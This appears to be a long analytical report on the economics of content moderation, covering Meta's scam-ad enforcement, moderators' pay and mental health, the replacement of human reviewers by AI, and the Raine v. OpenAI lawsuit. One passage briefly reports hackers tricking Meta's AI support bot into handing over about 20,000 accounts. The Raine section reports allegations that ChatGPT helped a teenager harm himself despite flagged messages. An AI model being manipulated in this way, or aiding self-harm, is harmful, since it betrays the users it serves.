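Stone is probably right that legitimate advertisers dislike scams, and their dislike affected which scams Meta fought first. In 2022 Meta classed scam advertisements as "low severity" and told staff to concentrate on fraudsters who impersonated celebrities and large brands. Staff noted that these scams might upset advertisers and public figures and so reduce revenue. People who lost money to an unknown fake shop had no such influence on Meta's revenue.

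### What a 95% threshold implies

Meta's software estimates how likely each advertiser is to be a fraudster. According to the documents, Meta banned an advertiser only if the software was at least 95% certain. Under that rule, 100 advertisers rated at 80% could all keep advertising, even though about 80 of them would be fraudsters if the estimates were accurate.

A threshold shows how a company weighs its two possible mistakes. Let p be the probability that an advertiser is a fraudster, w the cost of banning an honest one and s the cost of leaving a scammer alone. A ban then costs (1 − p)w on average, and doing nothing costs ps. Banning is the cheaper choice when

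p / (1 − p) > w / s

A company that minimises its expected costs and starts banning when the probability of a scam reaches t treats a wrongful ban as t / (1 − t) times as costly as a missed scam. The two mistakes count equally at a threshold of 50%, while a wrongful ban counts 19 times as much at 95%.

If a typical scammer takes $10,000 from users, a 95% threshold would minimise total losses only if each wrongful ban did $190,000 of damage. Some wrongful bans do serious harm, for example to a small shop that finds most of its customers on Instagram. But Meta can reverse a ban on appeal, while victims rarely recover money they have sent to a scammer.

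This calculation assumes that a correct ban costs nothing, which is wrong for an advertising company, because it also loses the scammer's payments. Suppose an advertiser pays the company v, and a scam costs the company L in fines, lawsuits and departing users. If the company looks only at these two amounts, it gains from a ban when pL > v, so its threshold is

t = v / L

A 95% threshold then means that L is only about 5% larger than v. A company with this threshold may find that scammers cost it little more than they pay, and it may not be worried about honest advertisers at all.

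The threshold alone cannot show which explanation is correct, but other documents give some support to the second. Staff expected fines of up to $1 billion, while the scam ads with the highest legal risk brought in $3.5 billion every six months. A document from November 2024 concludes that this income almost certainly exceeded "the cost of any regulatory settlement involving scam ads". It also says that Meta's leadership decided to act only in response to impending regulation, though Stone denied that this was company policy.

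Meta also treated large advertisers more leniently. It blocked a small advertiser only after at least eight flags for financial fraud, while some "High Value Accounts" could collect more than 500 strikes and stay active. Large advertisers run more advertisements and so attract more false alarms, which could justify some of this difference. A limit based on how much the customer spends, rather than on the share of its advertisements that break the rules, is harder to justify.

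### Charging suspects more

In 2024, Meta began charging higher prices to advertisers it suspected of fraud but was not certain enough to ban. It called these charges "penalty bids". They make suspected advertisers less likely to win auctions for advertising space and raise the price they pay when they win.

Discounting suspected scammers' bids can both deter them and earn money from them. Suppose, in a simplified auction, that the highest bidder wins and pays just enough to beat the next bid. An honest advertiser bids $6, and the company counts a suspect's bid at half its value. The suspect must bid more than $12 to win, and then pays just over $12 instead of just over $6.

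| Suspect's bid | Without the penalty | With the penalty |
|---|---|---|
| $10 | Suspect wins and pays $6 | Honest advertiser wins and pays $5 |
| $14 | Suspect wins and pays $6 | Suspect wins and pays $12 |

With one auction of each kind, the penalty halves the number of scam advertisements but raises the company's income from $12 to $17, though with different bids its income could fall. Stone told Reuters that tests in the months after the change showed fewer scam reports and slightly lower advertising revenue overall, so the policy probably deterred some fraud and was not simply a way to make more money.

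But the scammers who keep advertising despite the penalty are those who can afford the higher price, and they are likely to be the ones who take the most from each victim. Meta also earns more from a suspect who keeps winning auctions under the penalty, so it has less reason to lower its threshold for a ban. Meta found that more than half of the advertisements from Beijing Tengze Technology, one of its 200 largest advertisers, broke its rules against deceptive practices, and it responded by charging the company more. Meta says it later cut ties with the company.

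### The limit on lost revenue

According to a February document, the team that vetted suspicious advertisers in the first half of 2025 could not take actions that would cost Meta more than 0.15% of its revenue, or about $135 million out of $90 billion. The manager in charge wrote, "We have specific revenue guardrails." Stone said the figure came from a revenue projection and was not a hard limit.

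The $135 million allowance was less than 4% of the $3.5 billion that Meta earned in six months from the scam advertisements with the highest legal risk. However, the team could have removed more than 4% of these advertisements, because Meta can sell the space to the next bidder. If other advertisers replaced 90% of the lost income, the allowance would cover the removal of nearly 40%. Meta also planned a larger reduction than 0.15% of revenue. It aimed to cut the share of revenue from scams and other banned advertisements from 10.1% in 2024 to 7.3% by the end of 2025 and 6% by the end of 2026.

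Under such a limit, a filter's accuracy matters more than its running cost. Revenue lost when the team blocked honest advertisements by mistake counted toward the limit, so a filter with fewer false positives would have let the team remove more scams before reaching it. A filter that used less computing would not have helped, because running costs did not count. Running costs did matter in early 2023, when Meta was putting so much computing into virtual reality and AI that it told safety staff to restrict their own use and just "keep the lights on".

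In 2024, Chinese companies spent more than $18 billion advertising to users abroad on Meta's platforms, and Meta calculated that about 19% of this came from scams, illegal gambling, pornography and other banned material. A special team cut that share to 9% in the second half of the year. Meta then disbanded the team, and by mid-2025 the share had risen to about 16%. Stone said that the team was always temporary and that Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, had told staff to redouble their efforts worldwide. The earlier drop suggests that Meta knew how to remove many more of these advertisements.

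In May 2025, Meta staff found that 800 Chinese advertising accounts had run $28 million of banned advertisements in a month. More than three-quarters of the spending came from accounts belonging to protected partner agencies. When an employee asked whether Meta would punish those agencies, a colleague said no because "the revenue impact is too high". The enforcement team proposed closing accounts responsible for only $2.8 million a month, and first checked that the colleagues in charge of growth would not object. Stone said these numbers were not final and that Meta had removed dozens of accounts. Even so, the exchange about the agencies is unusually direct evidence of motive, because an employee gave lost revenue as the reason for not punishing known offenders.

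Human review does not always help potential victims. When software flagged an advertisement from a partner agency, Meta kept showing it until a person had checked it, which could take days or never happen. This reduced false positives for paying customers, but staff wrote that the delay gave scammers enough time to reach a large audience.

### Identity checks and the threat of fines

Meta knew it could also reduce scams by verifying the identity of every advertiser. Staff estimated that this would cost about $2 billion to introduce and could reduce revenue by up to 4.8%, or nearly $8 billion at 2024 levels. Up to four-fifths of the total cost would therefore have been lost revenue, which cheaper identity checks would not have reduced. Meta decided to verify all advertisers only where the law required it.

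Taiwan passed such a law, and Meta staff calculated that the fines, $180,000 for each unverified scam advertisement, would exceed the company's profits there. Meta complied. Taiwan's government says that investment scam advertisements fell by 96% and those impersonating people by 94%. In Meta's own tests in places with verification, scam advertisements fell immediately by up to 29%. The government's figures cover a longer period and particular kinds of scam, and Taiwan also scanned advertisements with an AI system, so verification alone probably does not explain the larger drop.

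When Meta blocked an unverified advertiser in Taiwan, its software showed the same advertisements more often in other countries. Staff noted that revenue and harm moved with them. Meta therefore recovered much of the income it would otherwise have lost.

In Japan, Meta tried to avoid a similar law. Staff learned which words Japanese users typed into its public library of advertisements to find scams, ran the same searches repeatedly and deleted what they found. They wrote that they wanted to make such material "not findable" for "regulators, investigators and journalists". Japan did not make verification compulsory, and Meta adopted the tactic in other countries. Stone replied that deleting an advertisement from the library also removes it from Meta's platforms, so these searches prevented some harm. But an advertisement that no regulator was likely to search for could stay up. Holmstrom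 and Milgrom's theory predicts this result when an employer, or here a government, can measure only part of the work.

### Lawsuits and regulators in 2026

The leak led to demands for information and a series of lawsuits. In a congressional letter in February, Rep. Amo's office (2026) asked Meta how much it spends on preventing and responding to scams. Santa Clara County, California, sued in May, accusing Meta of using its revenue "guardrails" to block anti-scam measures that cost too much (Insurance Journal, *California County Suing Meta Over Scam Ads*, 2026). Rhode Island sued in October. Stanciuc (2026), in *Rhode Island sues Meta, alleging it profits from scam ads*, reports that the state objects to Meta charging suspected scammers higher prices and wants the company to give up its profits from scam ads. Both complaints rely on the documents Reuters described, so they are not independent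 confirmation.

A federal judge in California dismissed a proposed class action against Meta over investment scams on Facebook, according to Law360's *Meta Beats Investors' Suit Over AI-Powered Facebook Scams*. He ruled that federal securities law barred the plaintiffs' state claims, so the dismissal does not settle whether Meta tolerated the scams. In July, other Facebook users were asking a federal appeals court to let their case continue, according to MediaPost's *Facebook Users To Court* (2026).

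The European Union's investigation drew on a wider range of evidence, including Meta's own answers and complaints from regulators in Ireland, the Czech Republic and Austria. On December 3, the European Commission announced its preliminary view that Meta had broken the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms. The Commission's *Commission preliminarily finds Meta in breach of the Digital Services Act* (2026) reports that millions of scam advertisements appeared billions of times in the EU. It faults Meta for weak detection of the fake accounts behind them and poor tools for reporting them. Meta "firmly" rejects the findings, according to Bot Mutiny's *EU Says Meta Failed to Stop Scam Ads on Facebook, Instagram* (2026).

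If the Commission confirms its view, it can fine Meta up to 6% of worldwide turnover. Based on 2024 revenue, the maximum would be almost $10 billion, ten times what Meta's staff had expected to pay and more than a year's income from the high-risk scam advertisements. The actual fine could be much smaller, or Meta may not be fined at all.

Meta is already verifying more advertisers. Verified advertisers brought in 55% of its advertising revenue in 2024 and later 70%. PPC Land reports that the company aims for 90% by the end of 2026, a goal it announced in March, after the leak and the first lawsuits but before the Commission's findings. The timing suggests outside pressure played a part, although staff had considered verifying all advertisers as early as 2024.

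### The cost of reviewing hate speech

The earlier leak came from Frances Haugen, a former employee who in 2021 gave thousands of pages of internal documents to the *Wall Street Journal* and US authorities. The documents date from when the company was still called Facebook, and several describe how it tried to reduce the cost of reviewing hate speech.

In August 2019, a Facebook employee wrote a note titled "Cost control: a hate speech exploration", proposing that the company review fewer user reports, fewer posts flagged by software and fewer appeals. *As hate content spiked, cost cuts at Facebook hit its review team* (Aryan, Mukul and Singh) reports that Facebook was spending more than $2 million a week on reviewing hate speech and had planned to cut that by 15%. The cut would save about $16 million a year, or roughly 0.02% of the company's 2019 revenue.

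Thalen's *Leaked docs show how Facebook tries to keep costs down* reports that about 75% of enforcement spending went on responding to complaints and appeals, and 25% on looking for hate speech before anyone complained. Reviewers took action on at most a quarter of the posts that users reported. The leaked note suggested cutting costs by ignoring "benign" reports and "adding friction to the appeals process".

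Facebook told Thalen that the note did not call for budget cuts, that the company had made none, and that its teams were spending more hours on hate speech every year. But the note's author wrote that "the cost reductions are coming no matter what we do". Both statements could be true if Facebook planned a cut and then dropped it, or if it reviewed fewer complaints while spending more on other work.

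In a note from May 2019, staff announced that Facebook would make it harder to report hate speech and would automatically close some reports without resolving them if few people had seen the post or the problem was not severe. The note's author said that reviewers could find worse material by looking for it themselves and that the company was over its budget for outside moderators, according to Platformer's *The tier list*. The first reason is a reasonable argument for preventing more harm with the same money, but the number of views is a poor measure of harm when someone uses a slur to threaten one person. In 2023, Facebook was still closing some reports with a message that it had too many to review, according to Axios' *Facebook's content-review black hole*.

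Facebook's software could not fully replace these reviewers. The Next Web's *Facebook wants you to believe its AI is working against hate speech* (2021) describes leaked estimates that the company acted on only 3–5% of hate speech and 0.6% of posts that were violent or incited violence. Facebook advertised that its software found over 97% of the hate speech the company removed. Both claims can be true because Facebook's percentage excludes the hate speech it left online. If users publish 1,000 hateful posts and Facebook removes 40, 39 of which its software found first, then the software found 97.5% of the removed posts, but 96% of the hateful posts are still online.

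Rosen (2021), in *Hate Speech Prevalence Has Dropped by Almost 50% on Facebook*, replied for the company that removals are the wrong measure, because Facebook also shows suspicious posts to fewer people. Hate speech made up about 0.05% of what users saw, down by almost half in nine months. That share is a better measure of exposure than the 97%, although it depends on Facebook's own definition of hate speech. Rosen also defended a high threshold for automatic removal, because a lower one would remove posts by people who describe or condemn the hate they have experienced. The audits of commercial filters found the same kind of mistake, which supports this concern.

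If a company cuts reviewers without improving its software, it has to either remove more harmless posts or leave more hateful ones online. Meta faces this choice again as it moves more moderation to AI in 2026.

The problem was worse in countries where Facebook had no suitable software. *The tier list* reports that the company had no hate speech classifier for Ethiopia during a civil war there. Building one for a new country typically took a year, and staff had to choose which countries came first.

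### From platforms to AI filters

Leaked documents give a selective picture. People who leak usually want to expose a problem, and employees who work on a problem write about it more than others. Platformer's reporter, who read hundreds of pages of Haugen's documents, found that people trying to reduce harm had written most of them. Such documents are good evidence of what staff knew and proposed, but often leave out what executives decided and why. For example, Reuters could not establish whether Zuckerberg saw the briefing notes on how scams moved between countries.

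The documents also concern posts and advertisements, and an AI company has different incentives when it filters users' requests. Meta loses about an eighth of a cent each time it declines to show a high-risk scam advertisement and leaves the space empty, whereas the AI company in the earlier example, which charges a flat monthly fee, saves about a tenth of a cent when it blocks a short dangerous answer. Meta's reluctance to ban scammers is therefore weak evidence that AI companies are reluctant to block dangerous requests.

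The comparison is closer when an AI company earns money from harmful use, as it does under per-token pricing, especially if the user is a large customer. A company that sells ads in its chatbot will also have to decide which suspicious advertisers to accept. The hate speech documents apply more widely because AI companies also pay human reviewers.

In these cases, Meta's record suggests that a company may measure a harm carefully, know a remedy that works and still hold back because the remedy would reduce its revenue. Cheaper filters would do little to change that decision, but a large enough fine could, as Taiwan's did. The documents cannot show how often AI companies make the same choice. Anthropic accepted many false alarms from its biology filter at launch rather than waiting for 95% certainty, but no comparable leak shows how much it expected them to cost.

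## Moderation workers and their replacement by AI

Social media companies outsource most human review, largely to contractors outside the United States. One contractor was Sama, a San Francisco company with an office in Nairobi, Kenya. Perrigo (2023), in *OpenAI Used Kenyan Workers on Less Than $2 Per Hour*, reports that its staff watched videos of executions, rape and child abuse for Facebook for as little as $1.50 an hour. Facebook replied that it requires its contractors to provide "industry-leading pay, benefits and support". According to *Meta's Missteps* (New America), a Kenyan moderator who sued in 2022 alleged that the contractor's job advertisements had not mentioned Facebook or graphic material.

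*Content Moderator Mental Health and Associations with Coping Styles* (Spence and DeMarco, 2025) cites research in which moderators had about 10 to 30 seconds for each decision and sometimes made thousands in a shift. A TikTok moderator told The Independent that she had to be "on target" every hour and that colleagues had given up breaks to get a higher grade. Moderators in Turkey who reviewed TikTok videos for the contractor Telus Digital sued the company, claiming it had fired them for trying to unionise (TBIJ, *TikTok workers sue employer over ‘union-busting’ firings*, 2025).

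### Labelling text for OpenAI's filter

AI companies need similar workers to build a filter, because it learns from examples that people have labelled. In November 2021, OpenAI began sending Sama tens of thousands of passages describing sexual abuse, violence and hate. About three dozen workers in Nairobi read and labelled them. OpenAI confirmed that their work went into a tool for detecting toxic text, which it later built into ChatGPT.

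Perrigo read hundreds of pages of internal documents, including payslips, and interviewed four of the workers. Sama disputed much of what they told him:

| | Workers and documents | Sama |
|---|---|---|
| Passages per nine-hour shift | 150–250 | 70 |
| Take-home pay per hour | $1.32–$2 | $1.46–$3.74 |
| Counselling | Rare, and for some only in groups | Individual and group sessions at any time |

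The minimum wage for a receptionist in Nairobi was then $1.52 an hour. OpenAI paid Sama $12.50 an hour, which Sama said also covered its other costs, such as benefits, team leaders and infrastructure. OpenAI said that it had set no productivity targets and that Sama was responsible for pay and mental health care.

OpenAI put the total value of the contracts at about $150,000, which would buy 12,000 hours of work at $12.50 an hour. In that time, workers would label about 93,000 passages at 70 a shift, or 200,000 at 150 a shift. The lower total fits "tens of thousands" better, although several people may have labelled each passage, or workers may have fallen short of their targets.

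The low wages saved very little money. Doubling take-home pay of about $1.40 an hour would have added roughly $17,000 over those 12,000 hours. Labelling is a small part of the cost of a filter that screens billions of messages. At Levenson's price of 0.003 cents per short prompt, $150,000 would pay for screening five billion prompts.

Labelling also required judgement. One worker asked OpenAI whether a story counted as sexual violence if a character's consent became ambiguous partway through, and the documents contain no answer. A filter trained on such labels reproduces the worker's decisions.

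All four workers said the job had scarred them mentally. One described recurring visions after reading about a man having sex with a dog in front of a child. Sama ended the work in February 2022, eight months early, after OpenAI asked it to collect images, including some in illegal categories. OpenAI said it had never intended to collect images of child sexual abuse and blamed a miscommunication.

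### Moderators' mental health

Larger studies also find high rates of distress among moderators, but the cause is less clear. *I've Seen Enough* (Gauthier, Ali and colleagues, 2025) surveyed 166 moderators recruited through contractors in India, Colombia, Mexico and the Philippines. It also compared 19 moderators in the Seattle area with 26 people there who labelled ordinary data or did technical support. Most of the international group earned $30,000 a year or less, while most of the Seattle moderators earned at least $90,000.

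On questionnaires, 26% of moderators in each group scored above the cut-off for probable post-traumatic stress disorder (PTSD), and 48% of the international group and 42% of the Seattle group scored above the cut-off for depression. These rates are far above those in the general population, but a questionnaire alone cannot establish a diagnosis. Five of the 19 Seattle moderators scored above the PTSD cut-off, but trained interviewers who assessed all 19 found current PTSD in one. The interviewers also diagnosed a current mood disorder in three of the moderators and in none of the 26 other workers. If three such cases were distributed at random among the 45 people, all three would be moderators about 7% of the time.

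Spence and DeMarco surveyed 160 of the roughly 200 moderators at an international entertainment company. About a quarter were in moderate to severe distress, and a third had scores associated with clinical depression. The high response rate makes it less likely that distressed moderators were overrepresented, as they may be in an open online survey. But company staff distributed the survey, so moderators who worried about confidentiality may have played down their symptoms.

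The two studies seem to disagree about exposure. In Spence and DeMarco's survey, moderators who saw distressing material every day had clearly worse scores than those who saw it less often. Gauthier and colleagues found that the number of hours a day spent on such material did not predict PTSD or depression, while a poor workplace culture was associated with more depression. However, most of their moderators spent about four hours a day or less on it, possibly because employers limit exposure, so hours varied little across the sample. The results could both hold if seeing such material daily does harm but an extra hour makes little difference.

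Neither study tested people before they became moderators, so neither can show that the job caused their symptoms. Both also left out people who had already quit, who may have been the worst affected. The work does not harm everyone. Half of the 89 moderators in Spence and DeMarco's survey who had moved from customer support said the change had improved their wellbeing.

### What a human review costs

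In *AI vs. Human Moderators*, Levi, Levi and colleagues (2025) compared the price and accuracy of human and AI reviewers on 1,500 videos from TikTok, YouTube, Facebook and Instagram. The researchers all work for Zefr, which sells brand safety services to advertisers, so it benefits from showing what AI can do cheaply. Human reviewers and six AI models decided whether each video belonged to a category that some advertisers avoid: drugs, alcohol and tobacco; death, injury and war; or children's content. They judged at most the first minute of each video.

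The human reviewers scored 0.98 on the F1 measure, which accounts for both false positives and false negatives, and the best models scored 0.91. The error counts below are estimates based on the precision and recall the paper gives for each category.

| Reviewer | Total cost | Cost per video | Safe videos flagged (of 677) | Risky videos missed (of 823) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Humans | $974 | 65 cents | about 13 | about 25 |
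| GPT-4o | $419 | 28 cents | about 46 | about 143 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite | $28 | 1.8 cents | about 117 | about 39 |
| GPT-4o mini | $25 | 1.7 cents | about 58 | about 125 |

The cheapest model cost about a fortieth as much as the human reviewers. Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite saved $946 but made about 118 more mistakes than the reviewers, a saving of roughly $8 per extra mistake. That saving is worthwhile for an advertiser, but it wouldn't be if each mistake closed a shop's Instagram account.

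The test probably makes the human reviewers look more accurate than they are. Their own labels served as the correct answers, and a senior colleague checked only a sample, so on a debatable video the models were counted as wrong whenever they disagreed with Zefr's staff. The models are also old by now. Still, some of their mistakes were crude. All six classed a Japanese video about caffeine addiction as drug content, and two made the same mistake with a video about a lawn care company called a "grass dealer". The models generally did worse on videos that were not in English.

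The price gap also depends on wages. At $1.50 an hour, a minute of a moderator's time costs 2.5 cents, not much more than the cheapest models cost per video. At the $12.50 an hour that OpenAI paid Sama, the same minute costs 21 cents, about 12 times as much as those models. A company therefore saves far more by automating a job in London than one in Nairobi, and it can also save money by moving the London job to Nairobi.

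Levi and colleagues recommend using AI as a first check and people as a second. Suppose a company has 10,000 videos to review, 100 of them risky. At the rates in the test, Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite would check them all for about $185 and flag about 1,800, of which 1,700 would be harmless. Having people review the flagged videos would remove most of these false positives and bring the total to about $1,360, almost 80% less than the $6,490 it would cost to have people review everything. Dropping the human reviewers would save another $1,170 but leave about 1,700 wrong decisions uncorrected.

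### TikTok's cuts

TikTok has been reducing its human moderation for several years. In October 2024, when it planned large cuts to its British teams, it told reporters that automated technology removed 80% of the rule-breaking material it took down. It also said it expected to spend $2 billion on trust and safety that year (TBIJ's *TikTok plans mass job cuts on UK moderation and safety teams* (2024)). In early 2025 it laid off dozens of moderators from a trust and safety team of 40,000, according to OECD's *TikTok Cuts Moderators to Boost AI Content Moderation* (2025), an AI-generated summary in a database of AI incidents.

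The largest known cuts in Britain followed in August 2025, when TikTok announced plans to lay off hundreds of moderators in London. About 400 lost their jobs, and some have taken legal action because the layoffs came just before a vote on forming a union (TechRepublic's *Sacked TikTok UK Staff Launch Legal Action Over Union Vote Timing* (2026)). Foxglove, a legal campaign group supporting them, points out that TikTok had said in June that it would hire hundreds more moderators (Workplace Journal's *TikTok faces legal action over unlawful union busting in London* (2025)). A second lawsuit concerns 11 quality analysts, all union members, whom TikTok made redundant in December (Workplace Journal's *TikTok hit with second lawsuit over union member redundancies* (2026)). If the workers are right, better AI was at most part of the reason for the cuts.

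Elton (2026) reports in *TikTok is cutting human moderators in favour of AI* that TikTok removed more than 188 million videos in the second quarter of 2026, more than 97% of them using automated detection. This percentage is a poor measure of how well the software works because, like Facebook's similar figure for hate speech, it leaves out everything that TikTok failed to remove. It would also rise to 100% if TikTok dismissed every moderator, even if the software got no better. The removals that did not use automated detection could number as many as 5.6 million in three months, or about 62,000 a day. Lynda Ouazar, one of the moderators who lost their jobs, told Elton that people protect the public from what the software lets through.

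### Meta's plan

In March 2026, Meta announced that more advanced AI would take on more of the enforcement on its apps over the next few years, and that it would rely less on outside contractors (Meta, 2026). The AI would handle repetitive reviews of graphic material and areas where offenders keep changing tactics, such as scams and drug sales. People would still make the riskiest decisions, including appeals against closed accounts and reports to the police. Meta promised to deploy each system only after it had consistently outperformed existing methods.

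In Meta's early results, the new systems caught twice as much adult sexual solicitation as its review teams and made over 60% fewer mistakes. They also found 5,000 scam attempts a day that no review team had caught. Meta said that they worked in languages spoken by 98% of people online, compared with about 80 languages before, but that figure doesn't measure how well they judge content in each language.

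In June the *Financial Times* reported that AI was already handling about half of the requests that would have gone to Meta's human moderators. Meta planned to raise that share above 90% for some types of content by the end of the year. According to The Decoder's *Meta employees warn AI moderation rollout is too fast*, the newspaper expected the change to save billions of dollars a year, while Meta disputed that cost was the motive and cited quality. Hutchinson (2026), in *Meta plans to replace 90% of content review staff with AI*, described the plan as a 90% cut in reviewers, a much stronger claim.

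In tests since March, Meta's AI had made 13% fewer mistakes than people and found 10% more real violations, according to new figures Meta gave The Decoder's source. These gains are much smaller than the ones announced in March for sexual solicitation, but that does not mean the systems got worse. The March figures covered one kind of violation, which Meta chose to announce, whereas the new ones are averages.

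The comparison also depends on how well the human reviewers worked. Someone with 30 seconds per decision and a quota will make mistakes that a better-paid reviewer with more time would avoid. A company that has spent little on its reviewers for years has therefore made it easier for AI to outperform them.

In spring 2026 Meta also cut about 8,000 jobs, a tenth of its workforce (The Straits Times' *Fear and anger brew inside Meta amid AI frenzy* (2026)). In November, employees told *The Guardian* that the move to AI moderation had been "a mess". They said the AI misses nuance, particularly outside English, and wrongly removes posts, while users find it harder than before to get mistakes corrected (Harrison Dupré, *Meta’s Content Moderation Said to Be Severely Broken* (2026)). One employee had tried to contact teams about a problem and found that they no longer existed. Some of the remaining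 "skeleton teams" had lost half their staff. Others had lost a third according to Harrison Dupré, but two-thirds according to bdnews24.com's *Meta insiders warn AI moderation push risks sweeping political consequences* (2026).

Bdnews24.com also cites the monitoring group Repro Uncensored, which recorded 210 account takedowns on Meta's platforms in all of 2025 and 657 in the first half of 2026, a sixfold rise in the monthly rate. But the group may simply have heard about more cases, and some of the takedowns may have been correct.

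### Why both accounts can be true

Meta's figures and its employees' complaints don't contradict each other, because an average can improve while the hardest cases get worse. Suppose reviewers make 100,000 decisions, 10,000 of which are hard because they turn on sarcasm, local politics or a language with little training data. The numbers here are invented, apart from the 13%:

| | Decisions | Reviewers' mistakes | AI's mistakes |
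|---|---|---|---|
| Routine | 90,000 | 3,600 | 2,250 |
| Hard | 10,000 | 1,400 | 2,100 |
| All | 100,000 | 5,000 | 4,350 |

The AI makes 13% fewer mistakes overall but 50% more on the hard cases. An employee who handles complaints from Turkey or Brazil would see mostly hard cases and conclude that the system was failing. This pattern is plausible, since outside audits found that some guard models also do worse on disguised requests and in some languages. Meta's averages don't show whether it occurs.

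Appeals can also change how many mistakes remain. If a full team of reviewers used to correct half of the 5,000 mistakes, 2,500 remained. If a smaller team now corrects only a third of the AI's 4,350, 2,900 remain, and users are worse off even though the first decisions have improved. Meta can't solve this by running the same model again, because a model that misclassified a post because of its dialect will probably do so again, so someone who knows the dialect has to review the post.

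AI has also caused problems in account support. Hutchinson describes how hackers got into about 20,000 Instagram accounts by tricking Meta's AI support bot into giving them access. Human agents can be tricked too, but a colleague would notice before it happened thousands of times.

Cutting reviewers may also make the AI worse over time. According to The Decoder, Meta's models learn from past decisions by human reviewers. When slang changes or a new conflict breaks out, the models need new examples, and a company that has dismissed most of the people who knew the language will have few new examples to give them.

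Reports required by the EU's Digital Services Act could test some of this. The largest platforms must report how accurate their automated moderation is in each official EU language, how many moderators they have for each one and how often they reverse a decision after a complaint. If the employees are right, accuracy should have fallen after March 2026 in languages such as Maltese or Latvian, even if it rose in English. A rise in successful complaints would also support their claim, provided that Meta still had enough staff to handle complaints. However, the companies measure their own accuracy, and the breakdown by language leaves out Turkish, Hindi and Swahili, which are not official EU languages.

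Aswad, Carozza and colleagues co-chair the Oversight Board, which Meta set up to review its moderation decisions. In *Meta’s Latest Approach Helps Deliver Content Moderation At Scale*, they welcomed the plan's potential to reduce wrongful removals and improve moderation in neglected languages, but urged Meta to publish its test results so that the public could see how the models perform across cultures and in conflict zones.

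### Whether automation spares the workers

The best argument for replacing moderators is that nobody should have to watch child abuse for a living. Aswad and colleagues list sparing reviewers the worst material as a possible benefit of the plan, and Spence and DeMarco's results suggest that moderators might be less distressed if they no longer saw such material every day. In this respect, replacing moderators could both save money and prevent harm.

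Many workers don't see the loss of their job as protection. One Sama worker recalled that when the company told staff it was ending the OpenAI work to spare them the material, they answered that they needed the work to support their families. Most moved to other projects and lost the monthly bonus of about $70 that they had received for handling explicit content, on top of a basic salary of $170. Others lost their jobs. Sama later stopped moderating for Facebook as well, which eliminated about 200 jobs in Nairobi.

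Unions add that automation often moves the harm to other people. John Chadfield of the Communication Workers Union, which represents TikTok staff in Britain, told TBIJ that AI relies on the "very human exploitation" of moderators in poorer countries. The OpenAI project supports this, because people in Nairobi had to read the violent passages before a filter could learn to recognise them. But it also shows why automation can reduce the total harm. A few dozen people labelled text for a few months, and the resulting filter could check far more text than they could have read.

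The moderators who stay may be worse off. In a hypothetical team, 100 moderators each review 500 items a day, 50 of them disturbing. An AI system then takes over 95% of the ordinary items but only half of the disturbing ones, because those need more care. The remaining work is enough for about ten people, and each of them sees more than 260 disturbing items a day, about five times as many as before, even though the team's total exposure has halved. Gauthier and colleagues recommend limits on daily exposure and better support from employers, which would protect these moderators but use up part of the savings.

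Meta's plan to have AI do the repetitive reviews of graphic content would avoid this problem if the models are good enough. In Zefr's test, GPT-4o mini missed about 7% of the videos about drugs, alcohol and tobacco but 28% of those about death, injury and war. Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite cost about $3 more for the whole test and missed 9% of the videos about death, injury and war, compared with 4% for human reviewers.

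## Court cases in which filters flagged harm

A company can cut its review staff and keep its filters running, but a filter's warning helps only if someone acts on it. Several lawsuits accuse OpenAI of detecting that a user was in danger, or was dangerous to others, and then doing too little. None has reached a verdict, and most of the details come from the plaintiffs' lawyers.

### Raine v. OpenAI

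Adam Raine, a 16-year-old from California, died by suicide on April 11, 2025, after months of conversations with ChatGPT. His parents sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, that August. According to the *First Amended Complaint* by the family's law firm, Edelson PC, OpenAI's moderation system scored every message and image. It flagged 377 messages for self-harm, 181 of them with more than 50% confidence and 23 with more than 90%. The flags rose from two or three a week in December to more than 20 a week by April. The lawyers write that OpenAI never stopped a conversation with him.

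They present these scores as what OpenAI recorded at the time. But OpenAI offers its moderation filter to the public, so they may have run the messages through it themselves after his death. In that case, the scores would show only what OpenAI could have known.

The detection also missed the last image Adam uploaded, which scored 0% for self-harm although it showed that he was in immediate danger. By April he was sending more than 300 messages a day, so 20 flags a week covered about 1% of them. A filter that judged each message separately would have found nearly all of them harmless. The clearest warning was the rising number of flags on his account, which a company can count at almost no cost.

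The family alleges that ChatGPT automatically refuses to reproduce copyrighted material such as song lyrics or film scripts and stops the conversation, and that OpenAI could have done the same for self-harm. Their evidence supports only part of this claim. In their example, ChatGPT declines to provide the full text of a book because it is under copyright. The refusal probably came from the model itself, and the example doesn't show that the conversation ended.

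The lawyers also point out that OpenAI's February 2025 Model Spec did not list self-harm as disallowed content, but covered it in a section with the instruction to "take extra care". They say the disallowed categories included copyrighted material, though the extract they reproduce is only the introduction to that part and does not mention it. The same version still prohibited ChatGPT from encouraging or enabling self-harm, but the family reasonably argues that the rule on copyright was simpler and firmer.

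Some of that difference is reasonable, because refusing to talk to someone in despair might hurt them, while refusing to print a song hurts nobody. But this does not excuse answers that help a person harm himself, which the family alleges ChatGPT gave. Copyright holders were also suing OpenAI at the time, so the company had a strong legal reason to get copyright refusals right.

The family traces the problem to May 2024, when OpenAI replaced its instruction that ChatGPT refuse self-harm content with instructions to let users feel heard, offer crisis resources and "not change or quit the conversation". The old rule covered content that "promotes, encourages, or depicts" self-harm, which would not obviously include a user describing his own despair, though the lawyers describe it as a ban on any discussion of suicide. In September 2025, a group of clinicians recommended that ChatGPT respond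 to any mention of suicidal thoughts by saying that it is not human and directing the user to a trusted person or a crisis line. This approach falls between a flat refusal and an open-ended conversation.

A company that wanted only to save money on computing would have ended Adam's conversations. He subscribed to ChatGPT Plus for $20 a month, but at the prices in Levenson's example, 300 answers a day of 500 tokens each would cost more than $65 a month. The family instead alleges that OpenAI wanted users to become attached to ChatGPT so that the company could dominate the market. The lawyers infer this mostly from published rules and public statements, which are weaker evidence of motive than the internal documents from Meta.

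### OpenAI's answer and the state of the case

OpenAI denies that ChatGPT caused Adam's death. In a November 2025 court filing, it said that ChatGPT had directed him to seek help more than 100 times, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not to Blame in Teen’s Death by Suicide* (2025). It added that he had told the chatbot he had been having suicidal thoughts for several years before he first used it. According to TechYes, OpenAI also argued that he had broken its terms of use, which forbid bypassing its safeguards or using ChatGPT for self-harm, and that Section 230 blocks the family's claims. OpenAI said that the chats the family had quoted "require more context" and gave the court that context under seal, so outsiders cannot check it.

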